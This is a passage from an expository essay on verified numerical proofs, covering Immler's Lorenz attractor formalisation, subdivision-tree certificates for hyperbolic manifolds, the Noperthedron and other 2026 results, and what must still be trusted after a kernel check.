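The choice of cuts and planes affected the running time more than verification did. Immler (2015), in *A Verified Enclosure for the Lorenz Attractor (Rough Diamond)*, had already enclosed the attractor with a verified solver, but without derivatives or cones. That computation took about 7,000 processor-hours, and the 2018 solver does the same task in about three. Immler attributes the speedup mostly to less cutting and fewer intermediate planes, which the earlier solver had placed automatically. Affine forms do not explain it, since both solvers used them. Nearly all of the 132 hours went to following the derivatives and cones.

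The generated program has 13,200 lines, slightly more than Tucker's solver and its interval library combined. The formal proof is much longer:

| Part of the Isabelle proof | Lines |
|---|---|
| Theory of differential equations and return maps | 12,000–16,500 |
| Affine arithmetic | 8,500 |
| Intersections with planes | 5,000 |
| Enclosures and their representation in the program | 5,000 |
| Following sets of solutions | 10,000 |
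| Lorenz attractor | 3,000 |

Only the last part, less than a tenth of the total, is specific to the Lorenz equations. The plane intersections needed 5,000 lines because computing the exact intersection of such a many-sided shape with a plane can take exponential time. Immler verified an approximate method that reduces the problem to finding the edges of a two-dimensional shape.

### The assumption near the origin

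The formal result covers the trapping region, the cones and the growth bounds for single returns, but it depends on an assumption about the cube around the origin. Inside the cube, the solver uses bounds from Tucker's normal form, and Immler did not formalise that part of the proof.

He assumes the following about solutions that enter through a thin strip in the top of the cube, where x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and x₂ between −0.00015 and 0.00015. They leave through one of two boxes, with

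- x₁ in [0.088, 0.12] or [−0.12, −0.088]
- x₂ in [−0.024, 0.024]
- x₃ in [−0.012, 0.13]

He makes a similar assumption about the arrows. The solver itself checks that every solution that enters the cube does so through the strip. By Tucker's linear formula, solutions leave where x₁ is ±0.1 and x₃ is between 0 and 0.1. The boxes therefore have at least 0.012 to spare on every side, about twice the 0.0056 that Tucker's program added as solutions left the cube.

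Taken literally, however, the printed assumption is false. The strip contains the point (0, 0, 0.1), whose solution moves straight down the x₃ axis towards the origin and never reaches either box. Immler's conclusions exclude Γ, the set of points whose solutions converge to the origin. The assumption needs the same exception, because anything can be proved from a false assumption. The omission may be only a simplification in print, but anyone who relies on the theorem should read the assumption in the Isabelle files.

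Removing the assumption would mean formalising more than 24 pages of Tucker's article, including the convergence of power series in several variables. Tucker's two interval programs for this argument would be the easy part, because they mostly evaluate a long list of fixed expressions.

### From numerical facts to a strange attractor

Immler states that he verified the numerical bounds in Tucker's proof but did not verify that these bounds solve Smale's problem. The formal theorem does not even establish that arrows grow in the long run, which Tucker had shown with a second program. Immler used an unverified program to check that the growth bounds in his 400 records are large enough for long-run growth.

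The rest of the argument, including the reduction of the return map to a map of an interval, is ordinary mathematics. Formalising it requires a theory of *manifolds*, spaces that look flat at small scales, and advanced theorems about motion on them. In 2018 the only formal theory of manifolds Immler knew of was in Mizar, another proof assistant.

No later work appears to have closed either gap. *Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2026) documents the current version of the Isabelle files, and its change history in the Archive of Formal Proofs ends with the Lorenz computation of September 2017.

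The missing mathematics is probably less of an obstacle now. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) presents a complete Lean proof of a theorem about three-dimensional manifolds. Mathematicians and AI agents did most of the work within half a month. *Smale's sixth problem for five bodies in the plane* (2026) describes a Lean proof for another problem from Smale's list. Building that proof takes about 860 processor-hours, more than six times as long as Immler's run, but its correctness depends only on Lean's kernel and the formal statement. Finishing the Lorenz proof in Lean would also require redoing Immler's numerical part there or finding a reliable way to transfer the theorem from Isabelle.

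## Proofs published with a subdivision that others can check

The Kepler and Lorenz proofs were formally checked years after the original programs ran. A proof is easier to check if it is published with its subdivision tree, the reason that settles each leaf, and a separate program that checks both. Gabai, Meyerhoff and Thurston did this in the 1990s for a problem with six variables in *Homotopy Hyperbolic 3-Manifolds are Hyperbolic*.

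### Hyperbolic 3-manifolds

A closed hyperbolic 3-manifold is a finite three-dimensional space with constant negative curvature and no edges. Gabai and colleagues proved that if a closed 3-manifold is irreducible (a mild condition) and homotopy equivalent to such a space (a fairly loose kind of equivalence), then the two are topologically the same. Their main computation shows that, with seven families of exceptions, the shortest closed path in a closed hyperbolic 3-manifold has a tube of radius (ln 3)/2, about 0.549, around it that does not run into itself.

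The search for exceptions starts by unrolling the manifold into infinite hyperbolic space, where the shortest path becomes a line with infinitely many copies. A motion f slides the space along this line by the length of the path, and a motion w carries the line to a nearest copy. Three complex numbers, or six real ones, describe f and w. Paths shorter than 0.0979 always have the tube, and so do shortest paths of length 1.29 or more, so only a bounded region of the six-dimensional parameter space remains to be searched.

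The program eliminates a box in this region by finding a *killer word*, a sequence of the motions f and w and their inverses that together give another motion of the same space. If this motion is shorter than f, then f did not come from the shortest path. If it carries the line to a copy nearer than the one w reaches, then w did not reach a nearest copy. In both cases, no manifold can have these six numbers. The program must show that the contradiction holds at every point of the box and that the word does not cancel out to no motion.

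Gabai and colleagues start from a box whose sides shrink by a factor of 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, from each coordinate to the next. Halving the longest side gives a smaller box of the same shape, whose longest side is along the next coordinate. The program can therefore cut the six coordinates in a fixed rotation and never produce a long thin box. *Hyperbolic 3-manifolds of low cusp volume* (2021), which uses the same method, compares this to A-series printer paper, which keeps its proportions when cut in half.

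Because the order of the cuts is fixed, a string of 0s and 1s identifies a box, with each digit specifying which half to take. For instance, the last coordinate starts with the range [−4, 4], and the 6th, 12th and 18th digits narrow it. If those digits are 0, 1 and 1, the range becomes [−4, 0], then [−2, 0], then [−1, 0].

The final subdivision has roughly 930 million boxes. Most of the region needs only words of fewer than 7 letters, but a few places need words of 35 letters. There are about 67 million billion words of that length, too many to try them all. Gabai and colleagues say they found their list "in an artistic rather than systematic mathematical way". How they found the words does not affect the proof, because the checker only has to confirm that each one works.

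### The stored tree and the program verify

The checker, a program called verify, reads the tree as a list of whole numbers. A 0 tells it to cut the current box and go to the lower half. A positive number tells it to eliminate the box with the condition on that line of a separate file, and then to move on to the next box. In one printed example, part of the list reads

0, 0, 7, 0, 1965, 0, 1929, 1929, 1996.

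The four zeros are cuts and the other five numbers are leaves. The last cut produces two halves, and `verify` eliminates both with the same word. That word also works on the whole box, but the error bound there was too large to prove it.

The list contains no coordinates, so it cannot leave a gap between two boxes. Each 0 splits a box in half, and verify must process both halves. Only the number −1 can leave a box out, and verify then lists the omitted box in its output. A separate run with its own file must eliminate that box.

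Part of the coverage argument therefore lies outside the program. Gabai and colleagues cut the starting box into 64 pieces, discard half as mirror images of the rest, and run `verify` on the remaining 32. A reader has to confirm that all 32 runs took place, and that every omitted box appears in another run or on the list of exceptions. In the Flyspeck project, HOL Light itself combined the results for the separate pieces.

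Eleven boxes could not be eliminated, and they combine into the seven exceptional regions. In each region, some words produce almost no motion, and numerical evidence suggests that they produce none at one point, where a real manifold exists. Further subdivision cannot eliminate such a point. Gabai and colleagues handle these regions with further geometry and a variant of verify called fudging. They print verify's code in an appendix and "encourage readers to produce their own verification programs".

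### Rounding errors bounded by analysis

For each box, the program verify stores a function of the three complex coordinates as a linear formula plus a bound e on the error. The coordinates are scaled so that each has absolute value at most 1. To multiply two formulas, it drops the products of variables and adds a bound for them to e. For example, (1 + 0.1z)(1 − 0.1z) equals 1 − 0.01z², so the program can store the constant 1 with an error bound of 0.01.

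Gabai and colleagues found interval arithmetic "too slow for our purposes". Their program uses ordinary rounding, to 53 binary digits, and increases e after each operation on the linear formulas to allow for rounding error. They prove by hand, in two chapters of analysis, that the allowance is large enough. A word of 35 letters requires a long chain of multiplications, so the allowance has to grow along with the errors.

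This removes the changes of rounding direction that made the old Kepler code hard to inspect. But if one of the formulas gave too small an allowance, verify would accept false enclosures, and rerunning it would not reveal the mistake, so a reader has to check those two chapters as carefully as the program. *Hyperbolic 3-manifolds of low cusp volume* still uses bounds of this kind and reports that they often outperform interval arithmetic.

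The *Annals of Mathematics* received *Homotopy hyperbolic 3-manifolds are hyperbolic* in September 1996 and published it in March 2003.

### The Noperthedron

In the seventeenth century, Prince Rupert of the Rhine predicted that one could cut a hole through a cube large enough for an identical cube to pass through, and John Wallis proved it. A solid with this property is called *Rupert*. A 2017 conjecture stated that every convex polyhedron is Rupert. In *A convex polyhedron without Rupert's property*, Steininger and Yurkevich (2025) disproved the conjecture with a 90-vertex polyhedron they named the Noperthedron.

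A solid is Rupert if one of its shadows fits strictly inside another. Two angles give the direction of view for each shadow, and a fifth angle rotates the first shadow within the plane. The Noperthedron is symmetric about its centre, so the proof need not consider sliding one shadow sideways. Proving that it is not Rupert means showing that no choice of the five angles makes one shadow fit strictly inside the other.

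Steininger and Yurkevich built the polyhedron by applying 30 symmetries to three points, which makes the search much smaller. A turn of 24 degrees about the main axis leaves the solid unchanged, so one angle of each viewing direction needs only a fifteenth of its full range. Because there are two viewing directions, this reduces the search region by a factor of 225. Two further symmetries each halve it.

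The *global* test rules out most of the region. The program computes both shadows at the midpoint of a box and looks for a vertex of the first that lies outside the second. If each angle changes by at most ε, points of the first shadow move by at most √5 ε and points of the second by at most √2 ε. A vertex that lies more than about 3.65 ε outside the second shadow at the midpoint therefore lies outside it everywhere in the box.

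With this simple bound, a vertex that sticks out by 0.01 rules out a box with sides of only about 0.0055 radians, and covering the region would take more than 500 billion boxes of that size. The actual test also uses derivatives at the midpoint, so it can rule out larger boxes.

The global test fails when the two views are almost the same, because the shadows nearly coincide and no vertex sticks out by a definite amount. The same difficulty arises with x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25, where boxes that touch the maximum never pass. Steininger and Yurkevich wrote a second, *local* test for nearly identical views.

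The local test picks three vertices on the outline of the shadow whose triangle contains the centre. Each vertex must be farther from the centre than the nearby parts of the shadow. If the first shadow fitted inside the second, all three vertices would be farther from the centre in the second view. But if the three vertices all face the viewer, a slight tilt of the solid slides them in roughly the same direction, and sliding a triangle that contains the centre cannot move all three corners away from the centre. The test makes this argument an exact condition on the whole box. It also covers views that look alike because of the solid's symmetries.

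A search program written in R cut the reduced region into about 18 million pieces and recorded which test applied to each. If the pieces were equal cubes, their sides would be about 0.04 radians. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, so its result was not yet a proof. Steininger and Yurkevich therefore proved versions of both tests in which every number is a fraction. These versions replace sines and cosines with nearby fractions and make the conditions strict enough to account for the difference. A program in SageMath, which can compute with exact fractions, then confirmed that each piece satisfies one of the two tests and that the pieces cover the region.

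This meant readers no longer had to trust the R search, but they still had to trust SageMath, the second program and the written proofs of the two tests.

### A shorter proof in Lean

A first formal version followed the published argument closely. Lean's *Rupert Counterexample* describes it while it was still unfinished. It already included proofs that a box contains no solution if its row in the original table passes the global or the local test, and that a box cut into parts contains no solution if none of the parts does. The theorem that a complete valid table exists still contained *sorry*, Lean's marker for a missing proof, so at that stage the formal proof established only that the polyhedron is not Rupert if such a table exists.

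Reservoir's *Noperthedron* describes a later version that finishes the proof with different mathematics. Its subdivision has 212,601 leaves, about 1/85 of the original's 18 million pieces. Lean checks the whole proof in about 5 minutes on a 16-core machine, using 1.2 processor-hours. If checking each of the 18 million pieces took as long as checking one of these leaves, the total would be about 100 processor-hours.

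The new proof describes the two poses by one viewing direction and the rotation from one pose to the other. It writes the rotation in *Cayley coordinates*, which avoid sines and cosines. In the plane, for example, a rotation by an angle α has cosine (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and sine 2t/(1 + t²), where t = tan(α/2). Multiplying by the positive number 1 + t² leaves only polynomials, and the three-dimensional formulas work the same way. The checker can then bound a polynomial over the whole box from its coefficients. The original global test instead computed the shadows at the midpoint of the box and allowed for how far they could move within it.

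The coordinates also make the nearly identical views easier to handle. Apart from the solid's symmetries, these views now lie around a single rotation, the identity. As the rotation angle approaches zero, so does the distance by which any vertex can stick out. The new proof handles this with an *exact blow-up*, which means dividing out the factor that makes a quantity vanish. For example, suppose we want to prove that t − t²/2 is positive for 0 < t ≤ 1. Subdividing the interval never finishes, because the enclosure on the leaf next to 0 always contains 0. Dividing by t leaves 1 − t/2, which is at least 1/2 on the whole interval, so a single leaf is enough.

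A further test for ordinary boxes checks whether any point on the segment between two vertices sticks out, as well as the vertices themselves. This helps when one vertex sticks out in part of the box and its neighbour sticks out in the rest. Reservoir does not report how much each change saved, but all of them allow larger boxes. In five dimensions, making the sides 2.4 times as long reduces the number of boxes by a factor of about 80.

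The checker also multiplies polynomials quickly by packing their coefficients into large whole numbers. To multiply 2 + 3x by 1 + 4x, one can set x = 1000 and compute 3002 × 4001 = 12,011,002. The groups of three digits are the coefficients of the product, 12x² + 11x + 2. This trick suits Lean's kernel, which has fast built-in arithmetic for large whole numbers.

The search program, written in Rust, uses floating-point numbers and takes about 15 minutes on 16 cores. The formal proof does not depend on it. One theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree for each of 15 starting boxes, then the Noperthedron is not Rupert. Its proof shows that the 15 boxes cover every case left after the symmetry reductions. Lean now checks both the coverage, which SageMath had confirmed, and the symmetry argument, which Steininger and Yurkevich had made.

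### Covers of unit arcs

In the 1960s, Leo Moser asked for the smallest region of the plane that has room for every curve of length 1. Keller (2026), in *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs*, proves that if the region must be convex, its smallest possible area is between 0.239 and about 0.2463. The best earlier bounds from refereed papers were 0.2322 and 0.2618.

For the lower bound, Keller chooses four curves of length 1 and proves that any convex region that can contain all four has an area of at least 0.239. He fixes the first, a straight segment. Each of the other three can turn and move in two directions, so there are nine variables. A curve far from the segment would by itself force the area above 0.239, so he only needs to consider movements within a bounded box.

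For each leaf, the certificate gives an ordered list of some corners of the placed curves. The shoelace formula, which computes a polygon's area from the coordinates of its corners, then gives a lower bound on the area of the region. With up to five corners, this works whatever their order. Longer lists need extra checks, because a list that goes round a triangle twice gives twice the true area.

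One list is often not enough for a whole box, so the certificate can use a weighted average of several. Suppose two lists give the lower bounds 0.236 + t and 0.246 − t, where t runs from 0 to 0.01 across the box. Each bound falls to 0.236 at one end of that range, but their average is 0.241 everywhere. The search program finds suitable weights with floating-point optimisation and rounds them to fractions. Any non-negative weights that add to 1 give a valid bound, so an inaccurate weight can make a leaf fail but cannot make a false leaf pass.

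The smallest area that Keller found numerically for the four curves is about 0.23944, which is 0.00044 above the bound he proves. This small margin requires a deep subdivision tree, with some leaves 68 cuts below the root. The checker uses integer multiples of 2⁻⁵⁶ and rounds outward. At every cut, it builds both halves from the parent box, so the leaves together cover the root, as Keller proves in Lean by induction on the tree.

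The proof of the upper bound uses a quadrilateral and a different kind of tree. If a curve did not fit into the quadrilateral, then for each rotation of the quadrilateral, at least one of two inequalities would hold. Some branches of the tree split on which inequality holds, much as activation splitting divides a query by the state of a neuron. Other branches split on the order in which the curve visits certain points. At each leaf, the certificate lists fractions. Multiplying the inequalities by these fractions and adding them implies that the curve is longer than 1.

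Lean's kernel accepted both certificates, without compiled evaluation. The running times differ greatly from those for the Noperthedron:

| Certificate | Leaves | Search | Formal check | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noperthedron | 212,601 | 15 min | 5 min | 16 cores |
| Arc covers, lower bound | 526,164 | 1 h 24 min | 3 h 56 min | 64 logical processors |
| Arc covers, upper bound | 12,663 | 2 min | 59 min | 64 logical processors |

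Keller's checking times include exporting the data to Lean, which produces 24,287 separate files for the lower bound alone. The number of leaves is a poor measure of the work involved, since the uncompressed certificates take up about 8,000 bytes per leaf for the upper bound and about 37 for the lower bound.

### The quadratic Tang–Zhang inequality

Gabai et al. and Keller store cuts in their certificates, and the checker computes the boxes from them. *Beyond Sendov's Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) instead stores the coordinates of every rectangle, so it has to prove separately that the rectangles leave no gap.

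The theorem concerns a polynomial of degree n whose zeros all lie within distance 1 of the origin in the complex plane. Its *critical points* are the n − 1 points where its derivative is zero. Sendov's conjecture from 1958, which Lech Mazur proved in August 2026, says that every zero has a critical point within distance 1. Zhang proves the stronger result that if one takes the distances from any zero to all the critical points, the average of 1/distance² is at least 1. This implies Sendov's conjecture, because if every critical point were more than 1 away from some zero, the average for that zero would be below 1.

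Zhang handles degrees up to 5 and degrees above a million by ordinary analysis. For the rest, he shows that a counterexample would have to satisfy certain inequalities whose main variables are the degree n and the distance a of the zero from the origin. Each rectangle covers a range of values for n and for a, and the checker proves that one of the inequalities fails throughout the rectangle.

It does so using the fact that most terms only rise or only fall with each variable. One of the terms is (n − 1)a/n. For n from 100 to 110 and a from 0.5 to 0.51, plain interval arithmetic gives a loose upper bound of 109 × 0.51/100, or about 0.556, because of the dependency problem. But the term rises with both n and a, so its largest value is 109 × 0.51/110, or about 0.505. The inequalities also contain integrals of convex functions. A convex curve lies below its chords, so the area under the chords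 is an upper bound for the integral.

The certificate has 6,593 records, one per rectangle, in 430 blocks of consecutive degrees, an average of about 15 per block. Within each block, the ranges of a must cover the interval from 0 to 1. Their endpoints are whole numbers divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so a program can test exactly whether each range begins where the previous one ends.

Zhang supplies two checkers in Python. The first rounds every operation outward but takes its interval routines and exclusion tests from the program that generated the certificate, so a bug in those routines could cause the same error in both the search and this checker. The second shares no code with that program or the first checker, and it uses exact fractions except when it computes powers. Each record notes which test applies, but the second checker does not use the note and finds a valid test itself.

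Both checkers still use the same formulas from the paper, so neither would detect an error in those formulas. The Lean proof addresses this by verifying how the formulas are derived. It also proves that the checker is sound, that the region is covered, that all 6,593 records are accepted, and that the final theorem holds.

### Zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many zeros in a strip of the complex plane, and mathematicians conjecture that none of them is repeated. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Knausgård, 2026) shows that the number of distinct zeros is at least 83.699 per cent of the total, where the total counts each repeated zero as often as it occurs. An earlier proof gave 83.625 per cent.

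The improvement depends on an inequality about any seven points in order on a line. The inequality is that a weighted sum of squares, which is large when the points are close together, plus 1/2736 of the distance from the first point to the last, is at least 0.004455. If that distance exceeds about 12.2, the second term alone is large enough, so a program only has to search a bounded set of values for the six gaps between the points.

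Knausgård took this inequality from a public repository and reran its interval program on separate hardware. The run verified all 2,168,370 nodes of the search, and its counts matched those of the published run. He did not read the program line by line, and like the second Flyspeck run, his rerun would not reveal a bug in it. One part of the program, which uses tangents to convex functions, settled 453,136 of the nodes, about a fifth. Nobody has yet replayed the certificate without that part.

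Lean checks several matrix inequalities and the final counting argument, but it takes the seven-point inequality as a hypothesis and does not check it. Other steps also remain outside Lean, including the link between the zeros and the matrices. Knausgård lists all of them, so a reader can see exactly what the formal theorem assumes. Lean reports that the proof uses only three standard axioms, but the theorem still depends on these assumptions because they are part of its statement.

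If the seven-point inequality turned out to be false, the new percentage would lose its proof, but the earlier 83.625 per cent would be unaffected, because only the last 0.074 percentage points depend on the unformalised search. To verify the search, someone could write a checker for its 2.17 million nodes and prove the checker sound in Lean, as Keller did for a tree with about half as many nodes.

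### The part that AI systems played

AI systems did much of the work in several of these 2026 proofs. For Keller's paper, models from Anthropic and OpenAI found the geometric reductions, developed the proofs, wrote the code and the Lean formalisation, ran the experiments and drafted the text. Keller directed the research and reviewed the results. Zhang developed the mathematical arguments himself and used ChatGPT to explore approaches, including one for degrees from 6 to a million. OpenAI's Codex generated his Lean formalisation.

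*Unimodality of Forest Independence Polynomials* (Li, Vallier and Zhang, 2026) proves that in a network of points without closed loops, the number of independent sets of each size rises to a peak and then falls as the size increases. An independent set is a set of points in which no two are linked. The proof covers its range of parameters with intervals and with boxes that have rational endpoints. AI systems produced both the new arguments and the formal proofs, and the accompanying Lean proof uses compiled evaluation in places.

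A proof that Lean has checked completely is no less reliable if an AI system wrote it, because the kernel checks every step. A reader of Keller's or Zhang's theorem can therefore focus on whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Knausgård also developed his arguments and Lean code with Codex and Claude, but his result depends on steps that Lean has not checked. The seven-point certificate came from work with AI systems, and to accept it a reader still has to read the interval program or trust it.

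## What must still be trusted after a formal check

Once a proof assistant has accepted a numerical proof, readers no longer need to trust the search program or the processor's rounding. They still have to trust the kernel, any other software that ran the computation, every step that carried a result from one system to another, the wording of the theorem, and the hardware.

### The kernel

HOL Light derives every theorem from three axioms and ten basic rules of inference. One rule takes the theorems "A = B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". As Hales and colleagues explain, the design relies on OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. OCaml sorts data into types, and only the kernel's functions can create a value of the type "theorem", so all other code has to call the kernel to obtain one.

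Hales and colleagues put the kernel at a few hundred lines. Adams also counts the code that sets up the initial theory and arrives at 900. He gives these approximate sizes for the versions of about 2014, where the core system includes the code that reads and displays formulas:

| System | Logical core (lines) | Core system (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 900 | 2,300 |
| HOL Zero | 1,250 | 3,900 |
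| Isabelle | hard to delimit | 18,000 |
| Coq | 13,100 | 46,600 |

One person can carefully read the 900 lines of HOL Light's kernel, which researchers have also formally verified. Adams still found a way around it with five lines of code. The constants for true and false are named T and F, and OCaml let a script overwrite the letters of a name. While T's name reads F, the kernel treats the theorem "true" as "false" and derives "false" from it. The script then restores the name and leaves no trace.

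Nobody would write those five lines by accident, but Adams warns that clumsy string handling in a large body of user code might have the same effect. He also thinks an auditor should consider that contributors might cheat. Flyspeck offered cash for each of about 700 lemmas and accepted any script that proved the agreed statement without adding axioms. To show the danger, Adams doctored one of the project's scripts so that HOL Light proved a false formula for the square of a sine, and challenged readers to find out how. The formula has a fourth power where a square belongs. For some angles it gives 16, although the square of a sine never exceeds 1.

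Other systems have had accidental flaws. Ondřej Kunčar found a contradiction in the way Isabelle2013-2 handled constants with several meanings. That code already included an attempted fix for an earlier contradiction from Isabelle2005. Coq 8.4 had several such flaws, including one in how it handled types with more than 255 constructors. Since 255 is the largest number that fits in one byte, the fault probably lay in how the program stored such types, not in Coq's logic. Coq's developers usually fix these flaws within weeks.

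A contradiction makes every statement provable, but it does not invalidate every existing proof. A proof is at risk only if it uses the faulty feature in a way that triggers the fault, and rerunning the proof in the repaired version tests for this. Adams does not conclude that the large proofs in these systems are wrong.

A second kernel guards against flaws in the first. Adams recorded the about 1.3 billion basic inferences in the main text of the Flyspeck proof and replayed them in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant built for checking other systems' proofs. The replay took about six hours and ended with the same theorem, with no added axioms. HOL Zero protects its strings from overwriting. It replays only the recorded inferences, so it runs no code from the project's scripts. Its developers pay $100 for any flaw that affects its trustworthiness, and when Adams wrote, the latest such flaw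 dated from 2011.

The replayed theorem assumes the results of all three computations, including the inequalities, so the box-by-box part of the proof still depends on HOL Light alone. Hales and colleagues write that the replay "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof", which is too strong for the Kepler conjecture as a whole.

### Running the computation inside or outside the kernel

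Suppose someone writes a checker in Lean for subdivision trees like the one for x(1 − x) < 0.3, and proves that if the checker returns "true" for a tree, the inequality holds on [0, 1]. They must still show that it returns "true" for the tree with eight leaves. With `decide +kernel`, Lean's kernel evaluates the checker by unfolding its definition until only "true" is left. With `native_decide`, Lean runs the checker as an ordinary compiled program and accepts the result.

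Keller used `decide +kernel` for both of his certificates. Lean lists only its three standard axioms as dependencies of his final theorem, and his build rejects any others, including the one that marks a missing proof. The trusted base is then Lean's kernel, including its built-in arithmetic for large whole numbers. The Kepler inequalities are also checked by a kernel, but HOL Light proves each arithmetic step as a separate theorem instead of evaluating a checker.

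Immler's Lorenz computation used Isabelle's command `eval`, which works outside the kernel. The command translates the solver into Standard ML, and nobody has verified this translation. The PolyML compiler then turns the Standard ML into machine code. Either PolyML or a separate library, GMP, handles arithmetic on integers of unlimited size. Immler points out that Isabelle itself runs on PolyML, so its users already trust the compiler. This is a fair defence of the compiler, but it does not cover the translation. Researchers are working on a verified translation to CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler.

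The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture also depends on compiled evaluation for its list of graphs. Isabelle went through about two billion intermediate and final graphs in a few hours using compiled code. Hales reports Solovyev's estimate that HOL Light would need about 3,000 hours to do the same work by inference.

In *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, Hellwig (2026) uses Lean to prove a 1996 conjecture about finite fields, and documents the use of compiled code in unusual detail. The large computations are done by 25 checkers that run outside the kernel, and the kernel checks the proofs that they are sound. Besides the kernel, a reader has to trust Lean's compiler, its interpreter and the compiled library code that the interpreter calls.

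Lean allows a programmer to attach faster code to a definition. The soundness theorem is about the definition, but a compiled run uses the attached code. If that code contains an error, a checker can return "true" for a false statement even though the kernel has accepted its soundness proof. Hellwig therefore added an automatic test that his project attaches no such code to anything the 25 checkers use. The library functions still have compiled versions, which must be trusted.

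Lean lists compiled evaluation among a theorem's axioms, so readers can see when a proof used it. Hellwig's proof uses an older mechanism, a single general axiom that compiled results are correct. The current `native_decide` records each result as a separate axiom. This helps with independent checking, though it does not make the results more reliable. Lean4Lean, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, cannot run compiled evaluations. If each compiled result in Hellwig's proof were a separate axiom, Lean4Lean could check the rest and leave 25 explicit claims for someone to confirm in another way.

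### Joining results from different systems

Flyspeck's main theorem in HOL Light assumes the inequalities and the graph classification, which states that every "tame" graph (one that could come from a counterexample) is on the project's list. The classification was proved in Isabelle, not in HOL Light, and a person translated its statement and all the definitions it uses into HOL Light's language by hand. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

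An error in the translation would matter only if it made HOL Light's definition of "tame" looser than Isabelle's. The assumption would then cover graphs that the Isabelle proof did not cover, and one of them might be missing from the list without any program reporting it. If HOL Light's definition were stricter, the assumption would be weaker than what was proved in Isabelle. The HOL Light proof would then have to show that every counterexample meets the stricter definition, and the kernel would check that proof.

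Several things reduce this risk. Hales and colleagues note that both systems read the list of graphs from the same file and that their logics are closely related. The statement also concerns only finitely many cases, so in principle one could write it out as a huge formula of "and", "or" and "not", which would mean the same in both systems. The translation was rote work that involved no mathematical reasoning.

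Automatic import from Isabelle into HOL Light was not practical. McLaughlin had written an import tool, but nobody maintained it, and HOL Light's kernel does not accept results from compiled code. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk translated the Isabelle definitions automatically into OCaml, and John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions, partly by hand. Hales writes that someone still needs to compare these definitions with his own.

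More recent proofs also combine systems. *An End-To-End Verification of Keller's Conjecture* (Gallicchio, Codel and colleagues, 2026) deals with Ott-Heinrich Keller's 1930 claim that if equal cubes fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. The claim is true up to dimension 7 and false from dimension 8 on. For dimension 7, a Lean proof reduces the claim to showing that a logical formula with 5.7 million clauses has no solution. A compiled program writes the formula to a file. The team split the problem into 2,771 cases and ran a solver on each, which took about 229 hours. Checking the solver's proofs took another 125 hours.

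The checkers have correctness proofs, but they run separately from Lean's kernel, so a reader has to trust that the formula in the file is the one in Lean's theorem. Gallicchio and colleagues also confirmed that the 2,771 cases cover every possibility, much as Flyspeck used HOL Light to recombine its 23,000 pieces.

### Whether the theorem says what readers think

A proof assistant cannot tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. The formal Kepler conjecture says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r contains at most

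πr³/√18 + cr²

centres of the packed balls, each of which has radius 1. To recover the familiar version, divide by r³. The number of centres divided by r³ is the share of the container that the balls fill, apart from effects at its edge. This share is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r tends to 0 as the container grows.

A small change in word order would have made the statement trivial. If it had read "for every packing and every r there is a number c", HOL Light would have accepted a proof within minutes, because only finitely many centres fit in any container and c could be as large as necessary.

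Hales and colleagues kept the statement short so that people could examine it. It counts centres instead of measuring volumes, so a reader does not have to check a formal theory of volume. They also proved in HOL Light that the definitions behave as expected. For example, they proved that the formal square root of a non-negative number is non-negative and gives the number back when squared, that the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … approaches a quarter of the formal π, and that no two different centres in a packing are less than 2 apart.

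Errors can also come from how a system displays formulas. HOL Light lets a variable be named "!y. y", where the exclamation mark means "for every". Adams uses such a variable to prove a harmless theorem that is displayed as "there is an x such that every y equals x". He therefore read Flyspeck's final theorem in HOL Zero, which displays formulas unambiguously. To audit a proof, he replays it, moves it to a trusted system, and then examines the display settings, the axioms, the final theorem and every definition it depends on. An auditor who works this way does not have to read the half million lines of proof scripts.

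Hellwig divided the work similarly. AI models wrote all of his Lean code, and he did not review most of it. He checked that the main theorems and the definitions they use express his results, and that the two published results he took as axioms were stated correctly. The main theorem uses only four short definitions of his own. Gallicchio and colleagues also tested their statement on a known case by proving in Lean that the conjecture fails in dimension 8. This proof would have been impossible if a mistake in the definitions had made the conjecture true in every dimension.

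### What Hales criticises in retrospect

Hales's sharpest criticism is of the graph program, which Flyspeck verified even though it was not written with verification in mind. He thinks one should never do this. Around 1993 he had designed an algorithm that draws graphs by adding one loop at a time. The Isabelle proof defines a planar graph, one that can be drawn without crossing lines, as any graph this algorithm produces. The main proof uses a different definition, so Hales had to prove in HOL Light that the algorithm generates all the graphs the proof needs. By then the old Java program had been translated into ML, then Isabelle, then HOL Light, and he found the work very unpleasant. The program stores the same information about a graph in several places, and he had to prove that the copies always agree.

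He also regrets having two versions of the argument, a book for people and scripts for HOL Light. Random seven-letter codes link each lemma in the book to its formal counterpart, but keeping the two versions consistent took considerable effort. If he did a second formal proof, he would want software to generate the formal text from the readable one.

The inequalities are also harder to recheck than they need to be. Most of the checking time goes into "hot spots", small boxes where the functions are nearly zero. Hales suggests centring the Taylor bound at the point where the function is largest instead of at the middle of the box. He also suggests choosing a better set of inequalities, since many different sets would prove the theorem. He wants the whole check to run on a single laptop instead of in the cloud, which would let far more people repeat it.

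### Hardware faults and the trust that remains

A memory error or a faulty processor could in principle make a proof assistant accept a false step. Adams considers this extremely unlikely to matter. A random fault is more likely to crash the program or make a valid step fail than to produce the exact false theorem that the proof needs, and it would have to produce the same theorem again when the check is repeated on another machine. Hales reports that at least three groups have run all of Flyspeck's checks: the project itself, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Repeating the checks guards against hardware faults but not against a bug in HOL Light.

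Formal checking only moves the trust somewhere else, and no further check can remove the need for it. A verified kernel depends on the proof assistant that verified it, the compiler depends on the operating system, and a person must still read the final statement.

The remaining trusted base is much easier to examine than what it replaces. The referees of the 1998 proof faced about 300 pages of text and tens of thousands of lines of code written for that one problem. An auditor of the formal proof can concentrate on HOL Light's core, the definitions in the final theorem and the two places where results were joined. The same kernel also checks every other HOL Light proof, so an error in it has many more chances to be found. Anyone can download the files and repeat the check.

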